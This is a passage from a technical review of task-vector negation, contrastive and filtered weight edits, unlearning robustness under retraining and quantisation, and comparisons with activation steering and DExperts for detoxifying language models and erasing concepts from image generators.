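| NegMerge | 20.8% | 19.2% | 17.3% |

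NegMerge is the best of the four for every model, by a modest margin. Kim, Han and Choe repeated the comparison on ViT-B/32 with vectors from seven collections of settings. NegMerge's advantage over the best single vector ranged from 1.0 to 2.9 points and was largest for the collection in the table.

Another experiment tested this reasoning by subtracting only the entries whose signs conflict. On a dataset of car photographs, this lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 40.2%. Subtracting only the agreeing entries lowered it to 27.4%, with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. The agreeing entries are clearly the better ones to subtract, but the conflicting ones also hold a good deal of the model's ability to classify cars.

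Adding the vectors gives stronger evidence that the rule spares other abilities. Adding the best single car vector to CLIP raised accuracy on cars to 86.6% but reduced ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 52.7%. With the merged vector, which is sparser, accuracy on cars was 87.1% and ImageNet accuracy fell to 61.7%, a drop about a third as large.

In a second set of tests, the goal was to make a ResNet-18 classifier forget a random 10% of its training images and end up as close as possible to a model retrained without them. Across four measures, including one of privacy, the average gap to the retrained model was 1.07 points for NegMerge and 1.62 for the best single vector. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more categories, the gaps were 17.46 and 17.54, so merging hardly helped.

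NegMerge needs no data beyond the forget set to build its vector, although choosing λ for CLIP still requires held-out ImageNet images. It also needs 10 to 30 fine-tuned models. An editor who planned to train these anyway saves time by merging them, because trying 20 values of λ takes 20 tests on one merged vector but 600 on 30 separate vectors. An editor who would otherwise train one model has to do up to 30 times as much training.

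Kim, Han and Choe tested only image classifiers, though they expect the method to work on language models too. Their reasoning doesn't address a problem with toxic text. If 30 models train on the same news comments, all 30 learn the format of a comment as well as the insults, and the weight changes responsible for both should agree in sign across the models. Agreement between runs can therefore show that a change came from the data without showing whether it contributes to the insults or the format.

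### Averaging predictions

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Task Simplex Arithmetic*, also start from the finding that task vectors vary with the training settings. They report that forgetting in vision-language models is less effective when the edited models' predictions vary more. To address this, they average the predictions of many models, each edited with a different vector.

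Suppose an editor has Q task vectors. Any mixture

w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂ + … + w_Qτ_Q

with weights that are not negative and add up to 1 lies in a region called a simplex, which has the original vectors at its corners. With two vectors the simplex is a line segment, and with three it is a triangle. The method treats every point inside as a plausible task vector. It would take far too long to edit and run a model for each point, so Dong and colleagues derive a formula for the average prediction over all of them, an infinite number of models.

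A network with one weight θ and output θ² shows how this differs from averaging vectors. If two edits give θ = 1 and θ = 3, averaging the weights gives θ = 2 and an output of 4. Averaging the two outputs gives 5. Averaging the output over every point between 1 and 3 gives

½ ∫₁³ θ² dθ = 13/3 ≈ 4.33

If the output were a linear function of the weights, all three answers would be the same. The method can therefore improve on a plain average of vectors only where the output is nonlinear in the weights.

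Dong and colleagues report better forgetting on a variety of datasets. Their method needs several fine-tuned models, as NegMerge does, though the formula is meant to keep the number small. In their example, the function being averaged is a vision-language model with a classifier attached. A text generator would be harder, because it feeds each token it picks back into the model, and averaging next-token probabilities differs from averaging whole texts. Like NegMerge, the method reduces the variation between runs but keeps whatever all the runs learned.

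### Filtering the vector through the original weights

Removing useful lessons requires some information about what they are. PerTA gets it from gradients on the data to keep, and Pham and colleagues got it for Stable Diffusion by testing which blocks of the network they could leave unedited. Ethos looks for it in the model's own weights, with help from a second dataset. For toxicity, it works as follows:

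1. Fine-tune the original model on harmless text of the same kind, such as civil comments, to get an auxiliary vector τ_aux.
2. Add τ_aux to the original weights, and split each resulting matrix by singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V are the matrix's principal directions.
3. Fine-tune the original model on toxic text. For each matrix, express the change ΔW in those directions: S = UᵀΔWV.
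4. Set every entry of S to zero if its size is below 3% of the largest entry.
5. Convert the result back into a weight change, USVᵀ. Together, these changes form the filtered vector τ_filtered.

The edited weights are then

θ_new = θ_pre + τ_aux − λτ_filtered

For example, suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has the principal directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 on both sides, and fine-tuning on toxic text changes it by

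ΔW = [0.26, 0.25; 0.25, 0.24]

In the new directions, this becomes S = [0.50, 0.01; 0.01, 0]. The cut-off is 0.015, so the filter keeps only the 0.50. Converting back gives 0.25 in all four positions, which preserves the large change without the small irregularities.

Gao and colleagues argue that small entries represent general knowledge, because the model already has plenty of it and further training hardly changes it, while large entries represent the new, unwanted knowledge. But the format of a news comment may also be new to the model, and then it would produce large entries too. The auxiliary vector is meant to deal with this problem.

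Without the filter, it turns the edit into a form of contrastive vector. If c is the change that both kinds of comment cause, and s and t are the changes specific to civil and toxic text, the edit is

τ_aux − λ(c + t) = (1 − λ)c + s − λt

The shared part c cancels completely only at λ = 1.

The results for OPT-1.3B, all at λ = 0.6, show how much each ingredient contributes:

| Edit | Toxic outputs | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
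|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 0.222 | 12.52 |
| Plain negation | 1.0% | 0.037 | 16.65 |
| Filter only | 1.5% | 0.045 | 16.60 |
| Auxiliary vector only | 1.0% | 0.020 | 12.68 |
| Both (Ethos) | 0.0% | 0.014 | 12.59 |

Nearly all the improvement in perplexity comes from the auxiliary vector. The filter by itself does no better than plain negation, and adding it to the auxiliary vector improves perplexity by less than 0.1. Ethos works well on this model mainly because it is a contrastive edit.

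The table also makes plain negation look weaker than it is. The negated model's perplexity rises steeply around a λ of 0.6, and the rule that Ilharco and colleagues used for GPT-2, which allows perplexity to increase by up to 0.5, would have excluded that value. A fairer comparison would choose λ separately for each method.

Gao and colleagues also detoxified a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions, using that fine-tuning as the auxiliary vector. On 200 instructions, half of them toxic, the share of toxic answers fell from 10.5% to 5.0%. Without the filter it fell to 6.0%, which is two more toxic answers than with it. The edited models did about as well as the unedited one on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading and programming, a broader check than perplexity alone.

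For social bias, they used pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. The more stereotypical sentences gave the vector to subtract, and the others gave the auxiliary vector. The score is the percentage of test cases in which the model prefers a stereotype to its opposite, so the ideal is 50. These are the results for the largest GPT-2:

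| Bias | Original | Plain negation | Auxiliary vector only | Ethos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 68.7 | 62.7 | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| Race | 62.7 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| Religion | 65.1 | 61.9 | 61.6 | 61.0 |

The methods hardly differ on gender bias. Ethos preserved slightly more of the model's preference for meaningful sentences over meaningless ones (90.9% against 89.2% for negation). Gao and colleagues describe the edit as learning the context and the word "men" and unlearning "women", so that the context cancels. But they used λ = 2, which makes the formula for the unfiltered edit subtract the context once instead of cancelling it. This may be why the auxiliary vector helped so much less than it did with toxicity. On the smallest GPT-2, Ethos left gender bias almost unchanged (62.6 against 62.7).

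A third experiment used no auxiliary vector. The task was to make GPT-Neo, a language model, forget 15,000 passages from the Pile, the public collection of text it was trained on. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the version with 1.3 billion weights reproduced the next 50 exactly 44.7% of the time. A GPT-2 model of similar size, which had not trained on the Pile, did so 1.9% of the time. Plain negation reduced GPT-Neo's rate to 3.8% and raised its perplexity from 11.3 to 11.8. Ethos reduced the rate to 4.4% with practically the same perplexity, so the filter again made no real difference. The result for plain negation is still encouraging because GPT-Neo learned these passages in pre-training, whereas most unlearning benchmarks use data from fine-tuning.

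All of these tests used text generators. Unlike negation, Ethos needs a second dataset and a second fine-tuning run. The dataset can be small. The toxicity test used about 23,000 civil comments, and the bias test derived both vectors from 1,508 sentence pairs. A close match for the unwanted data is easier to find for comments with toxicity ratings than for something like a writer's style.

### Removing what other task vectors have in common

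*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* uses other fine-tuned models to find which parts of a toxic vector the model should keep. If the toxic vector and a vector for answering physics questions change the model in some of the same directions, those directions probably have more to do with writing English than with toxicity. The method, DeVec, removes them from the toxic vector and subtracts only the rest from the model.

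For each weight matrix, it takes the change Wᵢ that belongs to model i and finds the directions in which that change can move the layer's output. The matrix Pᵢ projects onto these directions, which means that it keeps the part of any vector that lies along them and deletes the rest. The method then multiplies the projections together:

P = P₁P₂…P_k

A direction that all k models use passes through every projection unchanged, so it is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue 1. A direction that at least one model doesn't use at all becomes zero. Suppose the toxic change can move the output along axes 1 and 2, and the physics change along axes 2 and 3. Then only axis 2 passes through both projections. If one column of the toxic change is (0.4, 0.3, 0), its shared part is (0, 0.3, 0) and its unique part is (0.4, 0, 0). DeVec would subtract a multiple of the unique part.

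Real directions never match perfectly, so the method counts a direction as shared if its eigenvalue is above 0.85. With two models, the eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between their directions, so a threshold of 0.85 corresponds to about 23 degrees. With a higher threshold, the method missed shared directions, and performance on the control tasks fell. At 0.8, it counted some unique directions as shared and left more of the toxicity in place.

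The projections are informative only if each change uses a limited number of directions. A full-rank square matrix can move the output in any direction, so if every change were such a matrix, all directions would count as shared, leaving nothing to subtract. Some cut-off for very small changes seems necessary in practice, but the formulas don't include one.

The test model was Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The researchers made one toxic vector from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written hateful and harmless statements, and another from RealToxicityPrompts, and tested each on the dataset it came from. The control score averages results on tests of mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and question answering in several languages. Where there are two values, the first is for the ToxiGen vector.

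| Edit | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Plain negation | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |
| DeVec | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 / 34.7 |

The headline 47% reduction in toxicity on ToxiGen is a fall from 79.1 to 32.1, which is 47 percentage points, or 59% of the original score. Model Surgery, a competing method from 2024, trains a simple classifier on the model's activations to find the weights to change. It did better than DeVec on RealToxicityPrompts and slightly better on the control tasks.

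The gap between DeVec and plain negation is large, but the figures for negation come from the paper that introduced Model Surgery. If the fine-tuning settings there were different, part of the gap may come from a different toxic vector, because negation is sensitive to these settings. An experiment that varied the number of other models provides better evidence. As the edits grew stronger, performance on the control tasks fell quickly with only two chat models to compare against, and more slowly with the full collection.

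That collection is the main extra requirement. The main text mentions seven models and an appendix lists ten, all public versions of Llama 2 for subjects such as physics, clinical notes and the Roman Empire, or for following instructions. The method needs only the models' weights, not any accompanying data, but the result depends on which models the editor includes. Two of the ten are "uncensored" chat models. If these had also learned to produce abuse, the method could treat some of the toxic directions as common knowledge and leave them in the edited model.

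The same researchers also tried the method on the image generator FLUX, where they added styles instead of suppressing one. They combined LoRAs for three kinds of animation and one for pixel art. Adding the full vectors spoiled the pictures and lost the pixel effect, while adding only the unique parts gave clean pictures that mixed all the styles. The only evidence is sample pictures, without scores or human ratings. They suggest that the unique parts carry the individual styles, which would be useful for erasing one, but subtraction might still affect other pictures in ways this test could not reveal.

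### Does the edit affect all groups alike?

A model can keep its average performance on a control task while getting worse for some people. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues, 2025; listed for ICLR 2026) examines this in classifiers trained to detect hate speech and toxic comments, and to judge from a photograph whether somebody is over 30. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy on the data for each gender or racial group, added up the resulting task vectors, and multiplied the sum by a single λ.

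They used two measures of unfairness. The demographic parity difference compares how often the classifier gives a positive answer for each group. If it flags 30% of comments about women as hateful and 20% of comments about men, the difference is 10 percentage points. The equalized odds difference compares error rates instead, so it accounts for how many comments really are hateful.

When Llama 2 was used to classify hate speech in the gender tests, accuracy peaked at λ = 0.2, where both kinds of unfairness were relatively high. Above 0.3, unfairness fell and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Choosing λ by accuracy alone might therefore lead to one of the less fair settings. The study is inconsistent about how λ was chosen, describing the choice as based on held-out data in one place and on training data in another.

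The effects also differed between groups. Compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, the combined vectors improved fairness for five of seven gender groups but only three of eight racial groups. When Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues added one group's vector to a model trained on all groups, the vector for men reduced overall unfairness, while the one for Native Americans increased it without changing accuracy. Some of these differences may be noise, because the dataset has 2,057 texts about women but only 114 about non-binary people.

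They also prove an upper limit on the demographic parity difference:

2L × the sum over groups of |λ_g − 1| ‖τ_g‖

Here λ_g is the strength for group g, ‖τ_g‖ is the length of its vector, and L caps how fast the classifier's score can change with the weights. The theorem's limit is zero when every strength is 1, but the proof assumes that the model is perfectly fair at that point. It also assumes that the strengths add up to the number of groups, so a λ shared by all groups must be 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiments that varied a shared λ from 0 to 1.

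The study offers little direct evidence about suppressing unwanted text. It only adds vectors, and because networks are nonlinear, subtracting one may not have the opposite effect. Its measures also require a yes-or-no answer for each input, which a text generator doesn't produce. However, the study does give editors a reason to examine groups separately. Toxic comments may mention some groups far more often than ordinary text does. A vector trained on such comments could then contain a tendency to write about those groups, and subtracting it might make the model avoid them or write about them less well. To check for this, an editor could give the edited model the same prompts about different groups and compare the toxicity and quality of its responses.

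## Is the unwanted ability removed or only suppressed?

Most of the scores so far come from testing an edited model exactly as the editor left it, on the kind of input the editor had in mind. They show that an unwanted output became rarer, but not whether the edit removed the ability to produce it or only suppressed it. The ability is only suppressed if the weights still hold what the model needs to produce that output.

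### Why can't the original test tell?

Suppose a model's tendency to insult people is the product g × s, where the weight g responds to provocative prompts and the weight s turns that response into insulting words. Both weights start at 1. One edit sets g to 0 and another instead sets s to 0, and both edited models score 0 on the original test.

Suppose a different kind of prompt reaches s without going through g. The model with g = 0 produces insults again, but the model with s = 0 does not. Further training can also reveal the difference between the two models. If a harmless task depends on g, training on that task pushes g back towards 1 and the insults return, even though no training example contained an insult.

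The two explanations therefore predict different things once the conditions change:

| Change after the edit | Suppression | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | Some bring the behaviour back | None do |
| Further training on other data | The behaviour may return quickly | It stays away |
| Weights stored less precisely | The behaviour may return | It stays away |

A fair test compares the edited model with a reference model that never learned the behaviour, because even the reference model can produce an insult by chance or learn to produce one in later training. If the edited model recovers much more of the behaviour than the reference model shows, the ability was still present. If it doesn't, the tests may have missed an ability that remains.

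Sometimes a low score is a sign of suppression, as when Li and colleagues' edited classifier did far worse than guessing, but usually there is no such clue. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) criticises research on erasing concepts from image generators for testing few concepts, with overly simple and direct prompts.

### Forgotten pictures that come back

In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025, revised January 2026), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch as a reference. Their main experiments trained a ResNet-18 on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and then tried to make it forget 500 of them. The 500 were all airplanes in one version and came from all ten classes in another.

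The test deliberately used unusual pictures because accuracy on ordinary ones can't show whether a model retains information about them. A model that was never trained on a particular photograph of an ordinary airplane will still recognise it, because it was trained on many similar ones. A reference model retrained without the unusual airplanes classified slightly less than half of them correctly.

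Several unlearning methods lowered the original model's accuracy on the forgotten airplanes to around 50%, about the same as the reference model's. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the edited models a little more, using only pictures from the retain set. Their accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100%, while the reference model's did not change. The extra training included none of the forgotten pictures, so the edited weights must still have held information about them.

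The methods that failed this way include SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones while preserving its other predictions, and Circuit Breakers, which does something similar to the model's activations. The same pattern appeared with a larger classifier and two other image datasets. A method that other researchers had designed to withstand further training in language models gave no extra protection here.

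When the researchers replaced the retain set with pictures the model had never trained on, the forgotten pictures came back a little less readily. Training on old data again seems to help restore what the model learned alongside it, much as the harmless task restored g.

### Does a longer move forget better?

Siddiqui and colleagues found that two measures predicted how well an edit would resist further training: the distance between the original and edited weights (the square root of the sum of squared changes) and the error barrier on the straight line between the two models. Models that had moved further generally recovered less. Frankle and colleagues used the error barrier to define linear mode connectivity. There was a barrier between the original model and the retrained reference, but not between the original and the SCRUB model.

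How far the weights moved predicted resistance more reliably than whether there was a barrier. One new method successfully trained the model to create a barrier, but it moved the weights relatively little, and the model resisted less well than those produced by two methods that moved the weights a long way. One of these two methods rewards distance directly. The other adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the model by training it on the retain set.

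Deliberately increasing the distance improved resistance, so the link is probably more than a coincidence among existing methods. But distance may not be the whole cause. Random noise damages all of the model's abilities, and the repair restores only those the retain set covers, so the method may work because it destroys the old solution. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

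For negation, the distance is easy to calculate:

‖θ_new − θ_pre‖ = λ‖τ‖

With λ at most 1, subtraction moves the weights no further than fine-tuning did, and λ often has to be lower to limit damage to the control task. The straight line from the original weights to the edited ones probably doesn't cross a barrier, where performance on the control task would collapse and then recover. An editor who tries several values of λ measures performance along that line and would notice a barrier.

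By both measures, a short task-vector step looks easy to reverse, and further training could well bring back much of the unwanted behaviour. This is an inference, because Siddiqui and colleagues did not test negation. They also measured their distances in small classifiers and offer no threshold for a language model. The direction of the step must also matter, as the random vectors tested on GPT-2 showed.

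### What happens when the weights are rounded?

Companies and hobbyists often quantise language models, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this alone can undo unlearning. They tested gradient ascent and NPO, with and without protection for the retain set. With protection, the edited models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

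Their explanation starts from the rounding rule. For a group of weights stored with N bits,

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), with Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8. With 4-bit quantization, the step Δ is 0.1. If unlearning lowers another weight from 0.234 to 0.216, both values round to 0.2 and the change disappears. With 8-bit quantization, Δ is 0.00625, and the two values round to about 0.231 and 0.219, which preserves most of the difference.

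Rounding a model's weights erases most of the changes made by a small edit, but not all of them. If an edit moves each weight by a hundredth of a rounding step, about one weight in a hundred crosses a rounding boundary and jumps by a full step. The other 99 round to the same values they would have without the edit, so the rounded model closely resembles a rounded copy of the original.

Unlearning tends to make such small changes because researchers use low learning rates to protect the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues note that the peak rate in three popular benchmarks is at most 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3. A task vector comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which can use a higher rate, so negation may survive rounding better than these methods do. Subtracting only a small multiple of the vector would reduce that advantage.

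The closest test is in an appendix to the PerTA paper, where Cai and colleagues quantised the Llama model with 1 billion weights after applying PerTA-grad. These are the averages over the three TOFU tasks:

| Measure | Before quantisation | After quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Log forget quality | −0.69 | −1.34 |
| Utility | 0.556 | 0.560 |
| Extraction, forget set | 0.072 | 0.095 |
| Extraction, retain set | 0.376 | 0.421 |

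All four scores moved towards those of the unedited model, as they would if the edit had become slightly weaker. But extraction strength on the forget set was 0.726 before unlearning, so nearly all the forgetting remained. Average forget quality fell just below the usual threshold of −1.3.

Cai and colleagues conclude that PerTA still outperforms the other methods after quantisation. Their table doesn't support this, because it gives the other methods the same scores as they had without quantisation. They also don't report the number of bits for these results, although the rounding example shows that this number matters a great deal. They tested PerTA rather than plain negation.

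An edit that survives quantisation may not survive further training. Siddiqui and colleagues also rounded the weights of their image classifiers, and accuracy on the forgotten pictures stayed the same until the weights were down to about 8 bits, when the whole model stopped working. Further training, however, restored accuracy on those pictures almost completely. They suggest that quantisation undoes unlearning in language models because these models have many more weights and unlearning changes each one very little.

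### What do other inputs bring back?

Image generators accept more than text. Users can supply an embedding learned from a few pictures, or start from an existing picture they want to alter. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested three edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with such inputs. They used ESD, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and Receler, which trains the model to resist adversarial prompts. The concepts were ten everyday ones, such as airplanes and cats. The table shows the percentage of images in which an automatic detector found the erased concept:

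| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the concept | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Noise derived from a picture with the original model | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Noise derived from a picture with the edited model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

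The unedited model scored 96.1% on prompts that named the concept. Receler completely resisted adversarial prompts, but it didn't fully resist embeddings learned on the edited model and did little against noise derived from a picture. Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly break the connection between words and images instead of erasing the concept.

The last two rows are weaker evidence for this than they appear. They come from the hardest version of the test, in which the model receives no text and starts from noise made by running the generator backwards on a picture of an airplane. Running it forwards again roughly restores the picture. A model that had never learned about airplanes might also do this, and the benchmark doesn't include such a model for comparison. UCE's 95.2% is also unsurprising, because UCE changes only how the network reads a prompt and this test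 has no prompt. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) also checks how probable such starting noise is, and reports that edited models can still draw erased concepts from highly probable noise.

Negation was not in that benchmark. Pham and colleagues designed their version to work without depending on any particular prompt, so it should do better than ESD or UCE when the input changes. Lu and colleagues did include negation in several tests of this kind, beyond the searched inputs on which it had already held up better than ESD. They distinguish methods that make the model avoid a concept when somebody asks for it from methods that make the concept unlikely in general. These are the percentages of images in which a classifier recognised the concept:

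| Test | Negation | ESD-x | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the concept | 2.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Extra noise during generation | 11.0 | 30.7 | 2.7 |
| Finishing an image after 5 of 50 steps by the original model | 2.4 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| The same after 10 of 50 steps | 6.1 | 54.8 | 3.2 |
| Filling in a missing part of a picture | 66.8 | 69.1 | 61.7 |

When the original model began an image, the ESD-x model often finished it with the erased concept, but the negated model rarely did. The rise to 11.0% with extra noise may not mean much, because Lu and colleagues tried several noise levels and counted the image that best matched the concept. Seven independent attempts with a 2.2% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time.

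ESD-u did much worse than negation with extra noise and with unfinished images, but it did better when the models filled in a missing part of a picture. The classifier's percentages for this test are not very informative, because the classifier also saw the part of the picture that the researchers had left in place. A CLIP score for the filled-in area alone is more informative, and it was 29.5 for the original model, 25.9 after negation and 23.9 after ESD-u. After the researchers had used negation to erase Van Gogh's style, the model could still complete a recognisable *Starry Night*.

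On balance, negation comes closer to removal than ESD does, but the completed *Starry Night* shows some of the ability remained. Lu and colleagues did not train the edited models further, so they did not test the inference from distance. They also argue that adding noise gives an erased model some chance of producing the concept. The same is true of a model that never learned the concept, so removal can't require a probability of zero.

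### When is suppression enough?

Suppression may be enough for many users of negation. Suppose a company runs a chatbot on its own servers and wants fewer accidental insults. Its customers can send prompts but can't retrain the model or change its numerical precision, and most of them aren't trying to provoke it. If the edit lowered the rate of toxic answers from 4.8% to 0.8%, as it did for GPT-2 Large, a million answers would contain 8,000 toxic ones instead of 48,000, even if the model kept the ability to insult people.

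This reply is sound as long as the model is used under conditions close to those of the test. The company should therefore test the version it actually runs. If it quantises the model to save memory, scores from before quantisation may be misleading, and it should test the model again after each later round of fine-tuning. An image service that accepts pictures or learned embeddings also has to test those inputs.

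A company that controls the servers can add other safeguards. For image generators, Weng and colleagues propose finding the region of a partly generated picture that corresponds to the erased concept and replacing it with fresh noise. In the hardest test, this reduced how often the concept appeared from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler.

Suppression is much less useful when a developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them can leave out a safeguard of this sort, quantise the model or train it further. Many people quantise a model just to fit it on their computer, or fine-tune it for some harmless purpose, and the experiments with classifiers and language models suggest that either step could unintentionally restore what an edit had suppressed. For dangerous knowledge, a low score at release is therefore poor evidence of safety.

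The reply also fails when the law requires deletion. If someone uses Article 17 of the GDPR to have their home address erased, a model that seldom reveals the address doesn't satisfy the request. The model still contains the address if further training on other people's data could bring it back.

Negation adds another problem here because the company has to train on the address again to make the task vector. Anyone who keeps that vector can add it back and recover the old weights exactly, since θ_new + λτ = θ_pre. The company would have to delete the vector, the fine-tuned model, the original weights and its copy of the data. Even then, it would need evidence that the edited weights no longer contain the address.

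## When is editing weights better than steering activations or outputs?

Editing the weights is the better choice when other people will run the model or when generation can't use more compute than before. A developer who runs the model on their own servers can instead change its activations as it runs, which is called activation steering, or adjust its next-token probabilities before a token is chosen. Editing the weights isn't clearly better at suppressing unwanted outputs. In the few experiments that compare these approaches on the same model, the result seems to depend more on how precisely the developer targets the change than on whether it is made to weights, activations or probabilities.

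### Three places to intervene

The three approaches look alike as formulas:

negation: θ_new = θ − λτ

activation steering: h_new = h − γv

output arithmetic: z_new = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

In the second formula, h is the vector of activations for one token at some layer, v is a steering vector and γ sets the strength. Like Perin and colleagues, researchers usually make v from the difference between average activations on texts with and without the behaviour. In the third formula, which *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) introduced, z is the list of logits, one number per token in the vocabulary, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The logits z⁺ come from an "expert" model fine-tuned on good text, and z⁻ from an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on bad text.

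DExperts also works without an expert. The base model then takes its place, so z⁺ = z and the formula becomes

z_new = z − α(z⁻ − z)

If the anti-expert is a fine-tuned copy of the base model, its weights are θ + τ. Negation subtracts a multiple of τ from the base weights, while DExperts subtracts a multiple of z⁻ − z, the change that fine-tuning made to the logits, from the base logits. For a small τ, this change is approximately ∇z·τ, so the two methods produce approximately the same logits when α = λ.

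Task-vector negation and DExperts have different effects when the network's output is nonlinear in its weights. In the earlier example, adding τ raised an output by 0.5, but subtracting it lowered the output by only 0.1. DExperts with α = 1 would lower it by the full 0.5. This comparison is derived from the formulas. Both methods have detoxified GPT-2 Large, but the main tests used different prompts and classifiers, so their results aren't directly comparable.

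### Arithmetic on output probabilities

DExperts multiplies the base model's probability for each token by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities for that token, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the expert gives an insult a probability of 5% and the anti-expert gives it 20%, then with α = 2 the insult becomes 16 times less likely relative to a word to which both give the same probability. DExperts chooses only from the base model's most likely tokens, which together hold 90% of the probability, so the expert and anti-expert can't introduce a word that was very unlikely under the base model.

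Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. A larger model, GPT-2 XL, measured the perplexity of the generated text:

| Model | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| DExperts without the expert | 19.1% | 52.0 |
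| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Most of the reduction comes from the anti-expert. The expert mainly improves fluency, presumably because it cancels the style of online comments, as the second model in a contrastive weight vector does. The expert matters more for sentiment. When Liu and colleagues tried to steer continuations of negative prompts towards positive text, 36% were positive with both the expert and the anti-expert, but only 4% with the anti-expert alone.

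DExperts needs no access to the base model's weights, so it can be used where negation is impossible. Liu and colleagues applied it to Ada, a version of GPT-3 that they could reach only through an interface giving the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. The helpers can also be smaller than the base model. When both helpers were GPT-2 Small, the share for GPT-2 Large was 11.8%, though perplexity rose to 38.2.

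The drawback of DExperts is slower generation. A continuation took 0.094 seconds with the base model alone, 0.186 seconds with small helpers (2.0 times as long) and 0.334 seconds with large ones (3.6 times as long).

### When a weight edit and an activation edit are the same

A developer can write some activation edits into the weights without changing the result at all. Take a layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and let v be a direction of length 1 that represents toxicity. To project v out of the layer's output o = Wh, one calculates

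o − v(v·o)

The dot product v·o measures how much of v the output contains, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and o = (1, 2), the dot product is 2.2 and the result is (−0.32, 0.24), which contains none of v. Since o = Wh,

o − v(v·o) = (I − vvᵀ)Wh

Replacing W by (I − vvᵀ)W once therefore has the same effect as projecting v out of that layer's output on every input. If the layer has a bias term, changing the bias can also subtract a fixed vector. However, no matrix can subtract v only when v·o is positive, because a matrix applies the same linear rule to all inputs.

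*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) develops a more general theory of the links between steering vectors and weight edits.

Unlike projection, an ordinary task vector changes the layer's output from Wh to Wh − λΔWh, where ΔWh can point in a different direction for each input. The edit might therefore remove most of the toxic direction on one input and add to it on another. It also changes many layers at once, so later layers receive altered inputs. But it doesn't assume, as projection does, that toxicity is a single direction. Projection also removes that direction only from the edited layer's output, and other layers can put it back because each layer adds its output to a running total.

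### Projecting out toxicity

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, used this identity to detoxify language models. Their method, ProFS, removes several directions at once:

1. Run the model on pairs of toxic and harmless sentences. At each chosen layer, subtract the harmless activations from the toxic ones, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix T.
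2. Remove from each row its component along μ, the average activation for the harmless sentences.
3. Find the main directions v₁ to v_k in T by singular value decomposition.
4. Replace the layer's second feed-forward matrix W by (I − v₁v₁ᵀ − … − v_kv_kᵀ)W.

Uppaal and colleagues set k to 2 for GPT-2 Medium. They found that the first two directions corresponded mostly to swear words, and the next two to general topics such as politics. The average μ corresponded to commas and common words such as "the", which explains the second step. Without that step, the toxicity score fell from 48.0 to 9.9, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 29.7 to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. When the step was included, toxicity fell only to 26.8, but perplexity rose only to 32.5.

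The choice of layers matters just as much. Those results come from editing layers 15 to 24. Editing layers 1 to 10 instead raised the toxicity score to 74.6, so projecting a "toxic" direction out of the wrong layers can make a model more toxic.

ProFS needs little data. Fifty pairs of sentences were enough to lower the toxicity score to 30.6. Mislabelled pairs hardly affect it, because swapping the two sentences in a pair only flips the sign of a row of T, which leaves the main directions unchanged. With half the pairs swapped, the score was 28.2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, gave 51.4 with the same errors, which is worse than no training. For the same reason that it tolerates swapped pairs, however, ProFS doesn't distinguish the abusive end of a direction from the other end, so it removes both.

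Uppaal and colleagues also compared methods that act in all three places, on the same model and task:

| Method | Where it acts | Toxicity score | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.0 | 18.5 |
| DPO | Weights, by training | 36.3 | 19.0 |
| ProFS | Weights, by projection | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| Toxification Reversal | Activations | 27.9 | 18.7 |
| DExperts | Output probabilities | 13.9 | 26.4 |

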